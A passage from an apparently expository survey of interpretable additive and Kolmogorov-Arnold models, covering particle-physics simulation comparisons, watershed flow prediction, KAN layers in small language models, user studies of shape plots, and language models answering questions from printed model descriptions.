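| Full simulation | 0.6061 | 0.6062 |

The extra curves hardly help at the last two stages. They help more at the first, where the eight-curve network puts 2.1 percent of pairs in the wrong order and the deeper one only 0.8 percent.

Because the curves add up, Chattopadhyay could remove any of them and compute the score from the rest without retraining. Eight curves give $2^8=256$ combinations, few enough to test them all. Chattopadhyay then averaged how much each curve improved the result when added to the others. At the first stage, the programs differed mainly in the number of particles, and at the second, in the jets' mass and shape. In the full simulation, shape mattered most, followed by the number of particles.

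In another test, Chattopadhyay used the first-stage curve for the number of particles in the strongest jet to reweight the Pythia events, giving more weight to those more typical of Herwig. A separate network then distinguished the two programs less well. Its score fell from 0.594 to 0.513 at the second stage and from 0.607 to 0.546 in the full simulation. The drops were somewhat smaller on events held out for a final test. The first-stage curves for jet shape had no such effect, although shape mattered later on.

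The plots also show that the two first-stage curves for jet mass are unreliable. Both rise steeply where there are almost no Pythia events. When Chattopadhyay used them for reweighting, two events carried half of the total weight for one jet, and a single event carried half for the other. Readers can see the problem because each plot includes the distribution of the data and marks the five most heavily weighted events. A plot of the curve alone would have made mass look like a major difference between the programs.

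### Many small curves in a matrix

Another way to show more variables is to shrink the curves and arrange them in a grid. *KAN-Matrix* (De la Fuente, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) draws the shape of a relationship as a line in each cell and colors the cell by the relationship's strength. One version predicts each variable from each other variable separately, while the other uses all the other variables together, so each row in that version is an additive model.

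They tested the second version on 57 attributes of 671 American watersheds, to find which attributes predict the average, low and high flows of rivers. Average rainfall was the strongest predictor overall, but the slope of the land and the frequency of dry days helped predict only low flows. Predicting low flows took 12 attributes, compared with 3 for average flows and 5 for high flows. A separate random forest model predicted the flows with an r-squared of 0.768 from the two top-ranked attributes and 0.840 from the top 12. When the attributes were ranked by ordinary correlation instead, the values were 0.620 and 0.755. These scores show that the ranking is useful, but they don't measure the accuracy of the curves in the cells.

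A pairwise matrix for all 57 attributes would have 3,192 off-diagonal cells. These cells can also be hard to interpret. In simulated data on the Colorado River, so many pairs were strongly related that De la Fuente and colleagues could not separate their contributions.

An empty cell doesn't always mean that two variables are unrelated. With $x$ between $-2$ and 2, the matrix correctly shows a parabola for predicting $x^2$ from $x$, but the cell for predicting $x$ from $x^2$ is empty. Adding hidden units, which De la Fuente and colleagues suggest could fix this, would not help, because any function of $x^2$ alone gives the same answer for $x=2$ and $x=-2$. A cell can also be empty because its input is redundant. When the network predicts $x^2$ from both $x$ and $x^3$, it uses only $x$, so the cell for $x^3$ is empty.

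### Curves inside language models

Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, tested this approach on text. They trained a language model with about 10 million constants, which represents each piece of text as a list of 384 numbers and updates the list in six layers. They replaced the feed-forward part of each layer with curves. Each curve runs from one of the 384 numbers to another, which makes $384\times384=147{,}456$ curves per layer and 884,736 in total. At ten seconds per curve, a person would need more than a year of full-time work to look at them all.

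A program could reconstruct and measure every curve. Only 0.4 percent were practically inactive, and 87.8 percent were clearly not straight lines. Removing the least active 20 to 25 percent raised the model's prediction loss by less than 0.005, from about 0.29, but left more than 660,000 curves. An ordinary network tolerated a similar amount of pruning, so this tolerance isn't specific to curves.

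Many of the curves also looked simple. Alves and Vicente fitted six standard functions, such as a cubic, to the 50 most active curves in each layer, and 93 percent of the curves matched one with an r-squared above 0.99. But most of this simplicity depended on the choice of grid. These curves had a grid of only two intervals, so each was a mixture of the same six basic shapes. The share that matched fell to 18.7 percent with five intervals and 13.3 percent with ten, although the models were nearly as accurate. Training did make the curves simpler, since only about 63 percent matched in an untrained model with the two-interval grid.

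This work showed the arithmetic inside the layers, but not how the model uses language. Neither axis of a curve has a known meaning, so a reader can see that number 17 affects number 203 along a cubic without learning anything about words or grammar. The attention parts of the model, which combine information from different positions in the text, weren't replaced. Alves and Vicente note that claims about how the curves together cause the model's behavior would need separate experiments.

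The results also don't explain any existing language model, because Alves and Vicente trained the curves from scratch. They did draw curves for an ordinary layer by varying one input while holding the others at zero. As they point out, these curves aren't a true decomposition, because the inputs interact inside the layer.

Curves don't seem to make language models better either. On a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, two variants in which groups of connections share a function scored 62.8 and 63.1 percent, compared with 62.4 for an ordinary network. The fully separate curves that Alves and Vicente had examined did worse, scoring about 59 percent on a shorter version of the test, where the ordinary network scored about 63. They also used a tiny network for each curve in a larger model with about 125 million constants. This model had a perplexity (roughly, the number of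 equally likely options for the next word) of 20.96, compared with 16.58 for an ordinary network of the same size. That was a single run, and better designs may close the gap. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes that nobody has yet convincingly demonstrated Kolmogorov-Arnold networks at the scale of large language models.

### How people read the plots

Surfaces are harder to read than curves. In a perspective drawing, a high point far away and a low point nearby can appear at the same height on the page, and a ridge in front can hide a valley behind it. Zhang and Apley cite a 1984 study of graphical perception by William Cleveland and Robert McGill to warn about such errors. They suggest rotating the surface and adding a heat map with contour lines. A heat map hides nothing, but the reader has to judge slopes from the spacing of the contours. Ordinary curves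 for a few fixed values of the latent function avoid both problems, and Zhang and Apley draw three of these on one of their surfaces. They measured how accurately their plots match the function, but not how accurately people read the plots.

*Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) studied readers of additive models more directly. In the study, 57 people rated the mental effort of reading curves, using 144 plots in total. A simple formula based on the number of kinks in a curve predicted their ratings. An analyst could use the number of kinks as a rough penalty when choosing between surrogates with similar fidelity. But the study measured how hard the plots felt to read, and a smooth curve that feels easy can still mislead.

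The user study *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) distinguished between questions that people could answer from an explanation and questions about information it left unspecified. It found that people over-interpreted the unspecified information. Readers can easily do the same with component curves. For example, a curve for blood pressure shows how the prediction changes, but a reader may assume that it also shows what would happen to a patient who took medication. A test of readers should therefore include some questions whose right answer is that the plot doesn't show this information.

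The earlier study of bicycle rental plots used a model with far fewer curves than most networks in this section. None of these studies required people to trace an effect through several levels of plots, which is the hardest part of reading a nested form.

### Language models as readers

The reader can also be a language model. Singh and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the printed description of a fitted model and tested it with 200 questions, such as which input matters most, what the model predicts for a given case, or which input value would produce a given output. GPT-4o sometimes failed even with a linear equation. In one example it predicted outputs correctly but couldn't work backwards from an output to an input, although the equation contained everything it needed.

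On the 157 questions held out from the search for new models, linear regression scored 69 percent and a small decision tree scored 66. EBM, an additive model built from small trees, scored 49 percent. Its printed description grows with the data, and GPT-4o did badly with long descriptions of this kind. SmartAdditive, an additive model from the automatic search, scored 69 percent. It prints one coefficient for a nearly straight curve and a short table for any other curve. The format of the description therefore seems to matter as well as the form of the model, though EBM and SmartAdditive also differ in other ways.

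These scores probably understate what current language models can read, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. Two newer models ranked the descriptions similarly, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85, so the ranking doesn't depend on one model. Singh and colleagues didn't test people, and a description that suits a language model may not suit a person. A person can see the shape of a curve at a glance but would struggle to see it in a table of 50 numbers.

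Readable descriptions also helped AI agents analyze data. Singh and colleagues gave four agents ten of the new models and asked them questions about 13 datasets. GPT-4o graded the answers against analyses by human experts, and the average scores were 8 to 73 percent higher than with standard tools. On mortgage data, the printed coefficients showed a small effect of gender, and one agent's score rose from 4.6 to 8.6 out of 10. The coefficients came from HingeEBM, whose description leaves out part of the model, so an agent that relies on them should check them against the model's predictions.
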